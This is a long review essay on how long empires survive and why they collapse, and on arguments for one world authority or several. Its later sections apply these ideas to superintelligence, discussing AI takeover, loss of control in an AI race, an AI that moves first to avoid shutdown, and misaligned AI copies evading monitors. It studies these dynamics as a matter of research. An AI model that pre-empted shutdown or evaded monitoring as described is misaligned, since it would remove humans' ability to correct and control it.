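Samuel Arbesman studied the duration of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). He found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In such a distribution the risk of ending, which statisticians call the *hazard*, is the same every year. The chance of lasting at least $t$ years is

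$$S(t)=e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the mean lifetime. With $\tau = 220$, the yearly risk is about 0.45 percent, and an empire has a 63 percent chance of surviving a century and a 1 percent chance of surviving a millennium. Age makes no difference. An empire that has already lasted 500 years has the same 63 percent chance of surviving the next hundred as a new one.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires and again found an exponential pattern, with a longer mean lifespan of 298 years. Half of the empires lasted less than 210 years, close to the 207 that an exponential distribution with that mean predicts. The distribution also predicts that about six of the 168 would last a thousand years, and Ciliberti names five that did.

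The formula fits the longest-lived empires less well. It predicts 0.2 empires lasting 2,000 years, but the data contain two of about that length, Elam in ancient Iran and the Pandya dynasty in southern India. Pandya rule had long interruptions, so its length may reflect how the database joins separate periods. The database also counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from the exponential pattern, but he tested the curve on the same data he had fitted it to, which makes a good fit more likely.

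These studies are also less independent than they look. Arbesman took his data from Rein Taagepera, who had already observed that few empires or states last a thousand years. Taagepera had also observed that empires tend to shrink or collapse within a few centuries of getting close to their greatest size. Ciliberti used a different database, but many of the same famous empires are bound to appear in both.

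An empire's size is a poor warning sign of collapse. Ciliberti measured size by counting the modern countries each empire included. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and were still that large when they ended. Longer-lived ones usually shrank over the last fifth of their lives but were still large when they fell.

An empire can end in a complete breakdown or just a change of ruler. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, they kept the examinations, the bureaucracy and the tributary missions. The yearly risk of 0.45 percent includes both kinds of ending, so the risk of breakdown alone must be lower. But for an order whose value depends on who controls it, a change of ruler could matter as much as a collapse.

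To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a millennium, an order would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.01 percent, about 43 times lower than the average for Arbesman's empires. These data don't show that such a low risk is impossible, but they give no reason to think anyone has achieved it.

### Whether states weaken with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) later found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off, rather than staying constant. They applied survival analysis, which doctors use to study the risk of death, to two databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291 polities, and found this pattern in both.

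The aging of states only partly resembles human aging. A person's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes, while the risk of collapse for a state that reached its third century was high but stopped growing.

The table compares a constant hazard with an invented example of aging, in which the yearly risk rises evenly from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent over the first 200 years and then stays there.

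| Chance of surviving | Constant risk, mean 220 years | Constant risk, mean 298 years | Risk that rises for 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 63 percent | 71 percent | 80 percent |
| 500 years | 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 percent |
| 1,000 years | 1.1 percent | 3.5 percent | 0.4 percent |

If states grow more fragile with age, a good first century is a misleading sign of how long they will last. Survival over a thousand years looks unlikely in all three columns.

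Scheffer and colleagues suggest that a state may be worn down by environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions, which enrich a few at everyone else's expense. They did not test which of these is responsible. Slower recovery from setbacks would be a sign of such wear. The Pueblo farming societies of the American Southwest suffered crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

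Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, says droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether it survives them. Ciliberti puts more weight on rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. He infers this from a growth model that leaves out shocks and fits well until the last part of an empire's life. This is weak evidence, since internal decay could also explain why the model fails at the end.

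Researchers also disagree about whether aging is real. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that agrarian civilizations faced the same risk of collapse at every age, and cites a 2023 study by Anders Sandberg that reached a similar conclusion. A civilization can outlive many of its states, so states could age even if civilizations do not. But missing records could also make states seem to age when they don't. A state that lasted five years is less likely to appear in a database than one that lasted two hundred, so the risk to young states may look lower than it was.

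Dating empires is a problem for all these studies. Crusaders captured Constantinople and divided up the Byzantine Empire in 1204, the Byzantines recovered the city in 1261, and the Ottomans took it for good in 1453. A researcher who ends the empire in 1204 counts a lifespan about 250 years shorter than one who ends it in 1453. Scheffer and colleagues used ranges of dates to allow for this uncertainty.

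### Collapse with and without neighbors

Most states that ended did not bring down their whole region. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* defines a genuine collapse as one in which all the societies in a region go down and stay down for a long time. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave an influential explanation of why such collapses are uncommon.

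Tainter thinks societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, soldiers and public works. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less for the same resources. Rome paid for its early expansion with plunder, and once the conquests slowed, it still had to pay for the army and administration. Emperors cut the main coin's silver content from nearly 100 percent under Augustus to less than 5 percent around 270. A society in this position has few reserves for the next crisis.

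In Tainter's theory, such a society collapses only if there is a power vacuum around it. If it has strong competitors, one of them will take it over and go on collecting taxes and keeping order. When the Arabs conquered Egypt from the Eastern Roman Empire in the seventh century, its government did not break down. The Arabs kept the tax offices running, at first with many of the same officials.

This is an argument for having several powers, but they may also exhaust themselves together, because none can safely cut its army and administration while its rivals keep theirs. Tainter thought this had happened to the Maya cities. He also thought the next collapse would be global, because competing states now fill the world.

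How much safety several powers provide depends on how likely they are to break down together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five states has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any century. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all five states break down in the same century is one in 100,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a shock that breaks them all at once, the risk of total collapse rises to slightly over 2 percent, nearly all of it from the shared shock. A single authority exposed to both the 10 percent risk and the shock would have about a 12 percent chance of collapse.

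The **Late Bronze Age collapse** is the best-known case of several powers failing together. In the thirteenth century BC, Egypt, the Hittite Empire in Anatolia, Assyria, Babylonia and the palace states of Greece belonged to one network of trade and diplomacy. Their rulers exchanged gifts, and Egypt and the Hittites made a peace treaty after fighting over Syria. Within a few decades of 1200 BC, fire had destroyed most of the Greek palaces and the trading city of Ugarit, and the Hittites had abandoned their capital.

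The archaeologist Eric Cline, in *1177 B.C.* (2014), blames the collapse of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms on drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and the breakdown of trade, whose effects compounded one another. Bronze, for example, required tin from distant sources, so a break in the trade routes made it harder to produce tools and weapons. In 2023 Sturt Manning and colleagues reported tree-ring evidence of three very dry years in a row in central Anatolia, from 1198 to 1196 BC, close to when the Hittite state fell.

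Having several great powers did not prevent this collapse, and the links among them probably helped it spread. No neighbor was strong enough to take over Anatolia or Greece. But Assyria and Babylonia survived the collapse, Egypt held on with much less power, and the Phoenician cities on the coast of Lebanon prospered as traders.

The western Roman Empire shows what can follow when a dominant power fails. Its government lost control of one province after another in the fifth century, including North Africa with its rich tax revenues, and a general deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. The city of Rome's population fell from at least half a million around 400 to tens of thousands by the middle of the sixth century.

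The damage was uneven. In Italy and Gaul, Germanic kings took over with the help of Roman officials and Roman law. Roman rule in Britain ended around 410, and no organized state replaced it. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how people in Britain stopped using coins, building in mortared stone and making pottery on a wheel. The contrast supports Tainter's point about vacuums, though Britain had also been poorer and more remote from the start.

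These two cases do not show which system recovers better. The Late Bronze Age had several powers and suffered a regional collapse. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived, but it already had its own emperor, army and revenue, so the Roman world was no longer a pure case of a single authority.

### What survivors rebuilt from

After both collapses, people could relearn what they had lost from societies that had kept it. In Greece only palace scribes had known how to write, and writing disappeared with the palaces for about four centuries, until the Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Western Europe recovered much of Roman law from a collection that the eastern emperor Justinian had ordered in the sixth century, and much Greek science from Byzantine and Arab scholars.

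Distance also protected humanity. China did not depend on the Mediterranean, and the peoples of the Americas did not know it existed, so neither the Bronze Age collapse nor the fall of Rome could have ended civilization everywhere. To preserve that protection, a single world authority or a world of several closely linked powers would need to ensure that some regions could survive on their own.

Luke Kemp, who worked on the study of aging states, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that collapse was often good for ordinary people. He regards early states as systems of domination that grew where rulers could seize stored grain, control weapons and keep people from leaving. When such a state fell, its subjects escaped taxes and conscription. Resilience reports one calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum.

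Skeletons show that people in much of western Europe were taller after Rome fell, which suggests better food or less disease. But the survivors may have been healthier partly because there were fewer people to share the land and livestock. We can't tell from their height how many people died during the collapse. Later generations can benefit from the fall of a predatory state even if it was a disaster for the people who lived through it.

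Kemp thinks the next collapse would be harsher. Most people in ancient empires were farmers, who could keep feeding themselves after the government disappeared. In the United States today, fewer than 2 percent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, machinery and fertilizer from elsewhere. Governments also have nuclear weapons, which could make the collapse itself far deadlier. But literacy and printed books are now so widespread that survivors would be much less likely to lose writing, as the Greeks did, or most of their scientific knowledge.

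## What writers on superintelligence infer from these theories

A few writers have used theories about states to ask whether humanity would be safer from extinction under one authority or several. They reach opposite conclusions, partly because some imagine a world government that people accept, while others imagine an AI that defeats its rivals.

### The case for a unified world

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) defend the idea that humanity is living through a few centuries of unusually high extinction risk, which will be followed by lasting safety if we survive them. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century. If that risk never fell, humanity would have only a $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16 percent, chance of avoiding both for a thousand years.

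Jebari and Adler think a "world system of governance" could reduce the risk. They mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, have legitimate authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation easier. Either a world state or a close union of sovereign countries would qualify. Their argument concerns political institutions, so it does not directly cover a guardian.

They expect such a system to reduce extinction risk in three ways. First, it would prevent wars between great powers, the only states whose arsenals could plausibly end humanity. They doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter severe enough to cause human extinction.

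Second, it would end the security competition that makes great powers careless in peacetime. The Soviet biological weapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect similar haste in an AI race.

Third, it would help countries cooperate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded tests and protective equipment. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that even a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the danger unless countries had institutions they trusted, because the same system could push an asteroid toward Earth.

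The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that a world government would help only a little. As Jebari and Adler report his argument, a national government has a reason to protect its own citizens, while a world government would have a reason to protect everyone. But the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a world government's incentive would be only about 20 times as strong as the US government's. By the same reasoning, it would be about six times as strong as China's. Thorstad did not think this difference was enough to reassure anyone who considers the risk very high.

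Jebari and Adler reply that unity would also change the situation governments face. Two rivals may both dread a weapon and still build it, because each fears that the other will. Caring more about survival wouldn't stop them, but a common authority could. This reply works well for dangers that come from rivalry, but less well for dangers such as a laboratory accident, where a government's effort at prevention matters more.

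If extinction risk were 0.2 percent a year and rivalry caused three quarters of it, a world system that removed nine tenths of the risk from rivalry would reduce the total to 0.065 percent a year. The chance of surviving a thousand years would rise from 14 to 52 percent.

That would be a large gain, but Jebari and Adler count only extinction and leave out permanent tyranny, which the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* gives as the worst case for a world government. With the numbers above, a 13 percent chance that the world system becomes a permanent tyranny would cancel its benefit over a century, and a 74 percent chance would cancel its benefit over a thousand years.

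Jebari and Adler also argue that the world will probably unify, and they find a route to unity in each of the three main schools of international relations. Realists emphasize security under anarchy, liberals emphasize trade, institutions and democracy, and constructivists emphasize shared ideas about identity and status.

| School | Why the world would unify | Result | Why it would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
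| Realism (Daniel Deudney's version) | Nuclear weapons leave states unable to protect themselves alone | Shared control of the most dangerous weapons | Every state depends on it for security |
| Liberalism | Trade, institutions and democracy strengthen one another | A union resembling a worldwide European Union | Democracies have little reason to fight one another |
| Constructivism (Alexander Wendt's version) | War becomes intolerable, and people and states demand equal status | A world state | It guarantees everyone's status |

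The three routes support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because prominent members of these schools expect anarchy to continue. Mearsheimer, for instance, thinks that institutions mostly serve powerful states and that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer that satellites, long-range drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier. They also cite the growth of world trade, from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022, as evidence that unification could come within centuries. However, most of that growth came before 2008.

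In all three routes, the system lasts because its members accept it or benefit from it. That gives no reason to expect that an authority that took power by force would last, or that it would treat people well if it did. A guardian could come to power within months, before anyone had consented to it.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence in a society. He guesses that a single state will cover the world within 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. This state would not need a single army or leader, and he thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole planet.

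Part of Wendt's argument is that arms races make war more destructive, which gives states a reason to organize their security on a larger scale. But he doesn't think this is enough. Nuclear powers may keep deterring one another rather than give up their sovereignty, and states that would all gain from a common authority may not trust each other enough to create it.

The rest of the argument is about recognition, which for Wendt means being accepted by others as someone with rights whom they may not harm at will. People want recognition enough to die for it, and those who lack it will fight for it when they can, so it is hard to keep denying it to them. Following the philosopher Hegel, Wendt adds that even a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's respect, because he thinks the slave's opinion is worthless. Wendt concludes that only mutual recognition is stable in the long run.

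Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem left by the one before:

1. States do not recognize one another at all, and any of them may be conquered.
2. States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars, in which people die for smaller and smaller stakes.
3. States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
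4. States defend one another, but any of them can withdraw and rearm.
5. A world state makes recognition enforceable.

The world can slip back, as it did in the Second World War, but Wendt expects it to recover and advance. Great powers have the least to gain from the last step, but he thinks they will eventually take it because small states will acquire more destructive weapons or join together to form new great powers.

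A conqueror could skip the intermediate stages, but Wendt thinks its subjects would eventually break away unless it recognized them as equals. He gives the same reason when answering the worry that a world state would be despotic, which he thinks is possible but would not last.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that constructivists should be the last people to call any political outcome inevitable, because they think people's choices can move history forward or backward. Wendt's theory is also very hard to refute. He concedes that unequal orders have survived for long periods, and without a deadline, the survival of another one would not refute the theory. Waltz's prediction that a balance will eventually return is hard to refute for the same reason.

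A more serious problem is that Wendt's theory may give us no reason to expect a bad guardian to fall. In the theory, unequal orders fall because their subjects resist and repression takes a lot of resources. Automated surveillance and force could make repression possible with few resources, and an AI might not care whether anyone respects it. Even a kind guardian might count as an empire in Wendt's terms, since people would hold their rights only as long as it chose to respect them.

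### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, and compares states in the nuclear age to eggs, whose shells a determined attacker can easily break. But he does not want to give all the weapons to a world state. As Jebari and Adler describe his proposal, states would take weapons out of readiness, keep the means of using them apart, and slow every step toward their use. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them.

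Having several authorities helps much less if the same thing can make them all fail, as with states that face a shared shock. If they all relied on one faulty warning system, for example, it could lead them all to approve a launch.

Jebari and Adler count this arrangement as a form of unification, although it has no single ruler. It could end anarchy in the use of the deadliest weapons while leaving states independent in most other matters. They report that Deudney considers it stable, at least while there are no rival powers beyond Earth.

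Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that Deudney's proposal would work. He argues that authoritarian nuclear powers would see a system based on liberal ideas of mutual restraint as American dominance under another name, and that only a true world state would be enough. But those governments would have at least as much reason to refuse a world state, which would take away their weapons completely. Craig's objection shows that Deudney's proposal is hard to achieve, but it also suggests that a world state would be even harder.

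### The case for several AIs

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion from Jebari and Adler in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their question is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, not about whether one or several governments should control AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would have a better chance if a large number of AIs survive than if one AI defeats all the others. They ask us to imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI wins, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10 percent of them will be on our side.

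Whether they are right depends on how many friendly AIs it takes to protect us and on whether each AI succeeds or fails independently of the others. The table shows the results for a hundred AIs.

| Situation | Chance that humanity is safe |
| --- | --- |
| One AI | 10 percent |
| 100 independent AIs, and 5 aligned ones are enough | 98 percent |
| 100 independent AIs, and it takes 20 aligned ones | 0.2 percent |
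| 100 AIs that are all aligned or all unaligned | 10 percent |

The case for several AIs holds only in the second row of the table. Developers often use similar data and methods, and they could run many copies of the same system, so a hidden flaw in one AI might well be in most of the others. The Late Bronze Age kingdoms had a similar problem.

Greater variety among AIs would make their failures more independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a single AI might also find it harder to disable all its rivals. But they also point out that a method for aligning one kind of AI may not work on another.

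They add that humans could matter even if most AIs were unaligned, just as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. If two unaligned groups each have a strength of 45, and humans and their AI allies have 10, both groups have a reason to seek the humans' support. But if the two groups make a deal with each other, as Germany and the Soviet Union did over Poland in 1939, humans and their allies face a combined strength of 90.

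This hope is also in some tension with the rest of the draft, where Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, based on Fearon's account of war, that AIs do not avoid conflict by bargaining. An AI that is behind has no reason to make concessions, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. For the same reason, an AI might not keep its promises to humans once it no longer needed them. A coalition could still hold together if its members all feared the same enemy, but only while that enemy remained dangerous.

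Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs to a single one because they tentatively judge that persistent conflict among AIs would be rare, though they have no estimate of how rare. They admit that such conflict could reverse their verdict, because humans might die as bystanders. Even if humanity started with a 98 percent chance of survival, a 1 percent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone would bring that chance below 10 percent after about 227 years. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the same drop would take about 2,300 years. A single AI that was safe from the start and stayed safe would then have been the better gamble.

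Even without war, competition could also gradually weaken the protection that aligned AIs give people. If aligned AIs spend part of their income on people and their resources grow by 9 percent a year, while those of unaligned AIs grow by 10 percent, aligned AIs that start with half of all resources will have 29 percent after a century and 1 percent after five centuries. But a world of several AIs gives people more chances to learn from mistakes, because they could recover from a flawed early system if other AIs could contain it.

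*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* makes a more optimistic argument about both worlds. With several greedy superintelligences, humans could flee from one to another, so competition would limit how badly each one treats them. A superintelligence with no rivals would limit itself, because it would benefit from everything humans produce and ruining them would reduce that benefit. This second claim resembles Olson's point that a group member with a large enough share of a benefit will provide it alone. But the claim depends on human work being worth more to the AI than the land and energy people use, which could stop being true as machines improve.

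### Whether several AIs would survive the first contest

A world of several AIs has to come about before it can protect anyone. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI disables the second if

$$A < L + D,$$

where $A$ is the time it needs to prepare an attack, $L$ is how far the second AI is behind, and $D$ is how long the second needs to prepare a defense. If the leader is 60 days ahead and needs 6 days to attack, the second AI has no chance. If the leader is only 15 days ahead and needs 30 days, a rival that can defend itself in 3 days will be ready in time.

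These writers tentatively argue that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defenses, and that the leader's head start may well be longer than the time it needs to attack. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner, so a world of many powers, which they consider safer, may be the less likely outcome.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making war less likely by giving defenders a head start, making failed attacks worse for the attacker, and keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead. The last suggestion conflicts with the usual lesson of bargaining theory, that uncertainty about strength can cause war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this and explain that uncertainty causes war by preventing bargains, which the AIs they describe cannot make anyway. If the AIs could bargain, keeping them uncertain might make war more likely.

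### What the pursuit of a decisive lead could do

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. But the state might lose control of the AI, and the AI itself would then rule.

Alignment would not necessarily prevent a dictatorship, because an AI that obeys whoever controls it is aligned with a person who may not want to protect everyone else. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* gives the example of an American defense agency that builds the first superintelligence. If the head of the training program decided to seize power, the AI could defeat the army that the president sent to stop the coup.

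Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race for such an advantage. A country could lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of what it builds. They trace the danger of war to familiar causes. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles, so two governments could each believe it would win. And if one side's AI started to improve itself very quickly, the other side might fear that it would soon be helpless.

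Suppose a rival values its present position at 50 and expects to be left with nothing if the leader achieves dominance. It believes that a strike on the leader's data centers would prevent this but reduce the value of its own position to 30. It should attack if it thinks the chance of dominance without a strike is above 40 percent. If nuclear retaliation is likely and raises the loss from 20 to 45, it should attack only if that chance is above 90 percent.

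This helps explain why Rendall and colleagues are unsure that such a war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the rival's program, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But clear evidence that a rival's AI was improving explosively could push the estimate past even a high threshold. They point out that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

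A country that seeks dominance through AI is therefore counting on its rivals not to react. They might stay passive if they did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or still hoped to win. The first two become less likely as the technology becomes more powerful and the data centers get bigger. Rivals would still hope to win only if the race were close, and a close race leaves little time for safety.

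It is also unclear whether superintelligence would let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to do so. Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, say a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Even if Fearon is right, a false belief that a first strike is coming could start a war.

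The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

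The third danger comes from the race. Alignment takes time, and a government that fears defeat may accept a substantial risk of losing control of its AI. Humans and an AI that is not yet superintelligent could also face a security dilemma. People might want to shut the AI down before it became too strong, and the AI might expect this, so each side could have a reason to move first even if both would rather cooperate.

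Rendall and colleagues think the race is still avoidable, because China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

Writers on superintelligence recommend that countries research alignment together and share what they learn, even if they cannot agree on anything else. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing a good alignment method would make AI safer whether there were one system or several. But if every country adopted the same method and it had an undiscovered flaw, all their systems could fail together.

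## Which mechanisms would carry over to a protective superintelligence, and how much the evidence should count

Theories of hegemony and the balance of power explain war and peace through a few mechanisms, most of which depend on anarchy. The table lists six of them and how a guardian already in full control would likely affect each.

| Mechanism | Under a guardian | Condition that decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
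| Supplying public goods out of self-interest | Vanishes once the AI no longer needs people | Whether its goals include protecting them |
| Suppressing rivalry | Holds, and becomes stronger | Whether anyone can take control of the guardian |
| Fear of the strong power's intentions | Remains, but stops causing wars | Whether those who are afraid can still act |
| Balancing | Vanishes | Whether any power remains beyond its reach |
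| Overextension | Weakens, and may reverse | Whether control costs more as its domain grows |
| Rise of challengers | Weakens outside the guardian, may survive inside it | Whether it can detect and stop faulty copies of itself |

### Why a guardian would protect anyone

A hegemon in Olson's sense pays for order because its own share of the benefit covers the cost. Wohlforth, quoted by Monteiro, credits the United States with the "means and motive" to maintain institutions that ease local conflicts. A protective superintelligence would have greater means than any hegemon, and it would not have to bargain over who contributes. But it would benefit from human safety only while it needed something that people supply.

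Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens when that need disappears. Let $x_h$ be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and let $\gamma$ be the damage people could do to it, as a fraction of its full output. An AI that does not care about people will leave them enough only if

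$$x_h < 1-\theta+\gamma.$$

Suppose people need 10 percent of resources. If the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without people, a deal is possible even if they cannot harm it. If it would lose only 5 percent and people could destroy another 2 percent, it has no reason to leave them the 10 percent. Mohseni compares people in the second case to the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

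Beyond that point, people depend on how much weight the AI gives to their welfare compared with its other goals. Mohseni shows that this weight, $\alpha$, must be at least

$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b_H},$$

where $\kappa$ is what the AI can produce from all resources and $b_H$ is human welfare before AI, which is 0.63 in the model's units. If people need 10 percent of resources, the minimum weight is 14 percent when $\kappa$ is 1, 61 percent when it is 10 and 94 percent when it is 100. A more capable AI gives up more by leaving resources to people, so it has to care more about them.

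The exact percentages depend on the choice of units. The rise toward 100 percent also depends on the AI having goals it can never satisfy. If technology reduced the resources people need as fast as it increased the AI's abilities, neither $\kappa x_h$ nor the minimum would change. Mohseni doubts this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy.

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals might leave people alone, but adds that people may also want to be able to correct it, and that it would have to care about them to accept correction. In either case the AI's conduct depends on its goals, so hegemonic stability theory gives us no reason to expect a guardian to protect people, even if the theory is right about states.

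### Rivalry, fear and balancing

Wohlforth claims that states stop competing for first place when none of them can win it. This should hold even better under a guardian than it did under the United States. States would also have little reason to arm against one another if the guardian would stop any attack.

People could still compete for control of the guardian, as Roman generals competed for the throne. If a few officials could change its instructions, rivals would want their positions because they would carry more power than any ruler has had. Making the instructions impossible to change would remove the reason to compete, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the guardian's mistakes.

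Fear would probably be greater under a guardian. In Monteiro's theory, weak states arm because they cannot be sure what a sole great power will do next, and a guardian would be further ahead and harder to understand than any government. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects people and AIs to misjudge each other, because AI systems are hard to interpret, their abilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently.

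However, Goldstein limits this analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to a person who steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. Under an established guardian, fear would stop causing wars because frightened people could not act on their fear.

We could learn little from such a peace about how the guardian treated people. As Mohseni explains, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose people had 100 before AI and would have 60 if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need to offer only slightly more than 60, and people would be right to accept. A dataset of wars would record this as a success, although people had lost almost 40.

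Balancing would disappear under a singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The comparison of eight historical studies found that hegemony was most likely to last where the leader could govern its conquests and no new powers arrived from outside. A guardian would probably meet both conditions, at least until there were independent colonies in space. That history is fairly good evidence that a guardian's rule would last, but not that it would be good.

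### Overextension and challengers

Empires often became harder to pay for as they grew, because each new province needed soldiers and officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler spends 20 percent of its income on control, and that the cost of control grows one percentage point a year faster than income. Control would take all of the ruler's income after about 160 years. If the cost grew more slowly than income, the ruler would never reach that point.

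A protective superintelligence could copy its own software instead of training officials, and if it ruled the whole world, it would have no frontier to defend. The share of its resources needed for administration and defense might therefore fall as it expanded, whereas Rome's rose.

A superintelligence would still face some limits, several of which Fearon describes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). No intelligence can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, because it lacks the information. Carrying out even a brilliant plan takes thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and who know things the planner does not. The economist Kenneth Arrow also proved that no method of combining people's preferences into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions at once, and this holds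 however intelligent the machine using the method is.

A guardian that tried to run every economy and health system would face more of these difficulties than one that only prevented catastrophes. Preventing catastrophes is also closer to a guardian's purpose, but there is no evidence in the history of empires that a supreme power usually keeps to a narrow task.

In Gilpin's theory, leading states declined because wealth and technology spread to others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a country or company might prevent this. While it was ahead, it could seize untapped sources of power, file broad patents on an unprecedented scale, and influence regulation in its own favor. A guardian could do all of this and also forbid rival projects.

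A challenger might instead come from among the guardian's own copies. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share $x_a$ for people and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when

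$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

Suppose that aligned variants leave 10 percent of their resources for people and that monitors take half the resources of any misaligned variant they detect. If the monitors detect 60 percent of misaligned variants, the average penalty is 30 percent, so misaligned variants lose more than aligned ones give up. If the monitors detect only 15 percent, the average penalty is 7.5 percent, and the misaligned variants gradually take over because they keep more than aligned ones.

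Drawing the monitors from the same population of AIs creates a further danger, because some of them will be misaligned too. If the detection rate starts at 60 percent, misaligned variants take over once they exceed about 67 percent of the population, but if it starts at 25 percent, they need to exceed only 20 percent. A guardian that made perfect copies of itself and checked them reliably would avoid this problem. Whether challengers arise therefore depends partly on engineering, which we can't judge from the history of states.

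### What permanence would add and remove

Many of the worst wars between great powers were about who would lead, and many civil wars were about who would rule. A permanent guardian would end both kinds if nobody could compete for its position. It would also end two ways people have escaped bad rule, because no foreign army could defeat it and it would not die of old age. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and within months of Stalin's death in 1953 his successors released about a million prisoners.

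To compare these two effects in a simplified example, suppose each new world order has a 10 percent chance of being bad and orders last 220 years on average, like the empires in Arbesman's data. The order would then change about 45 times in 10,000 years. If each change has a probability $r$ of ending in human extinction, the chance of surviving them all is $(1-r)^{45}$. A permanent order has a 90 percent chance of being good from the start. These chances are equal when $r$ is about 0.23 percent, so permanence is safer if more than about one change in 430 would kill everyone.

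This calculation assumes that a temporary tyranny does no lasting damage and that a good guardian stays good. But an authority can keep its power permanently while its goals change, and people under a guardian would need both its power and its good goals to last. If a good guardian had a 0.01 percent chance of turning bad each year, the chance that it was good at first and remained so for 10,000 years would be only 33 percent. Permanence would then be safer only if each change of order carried an extinction risk above about 2.4 percent.

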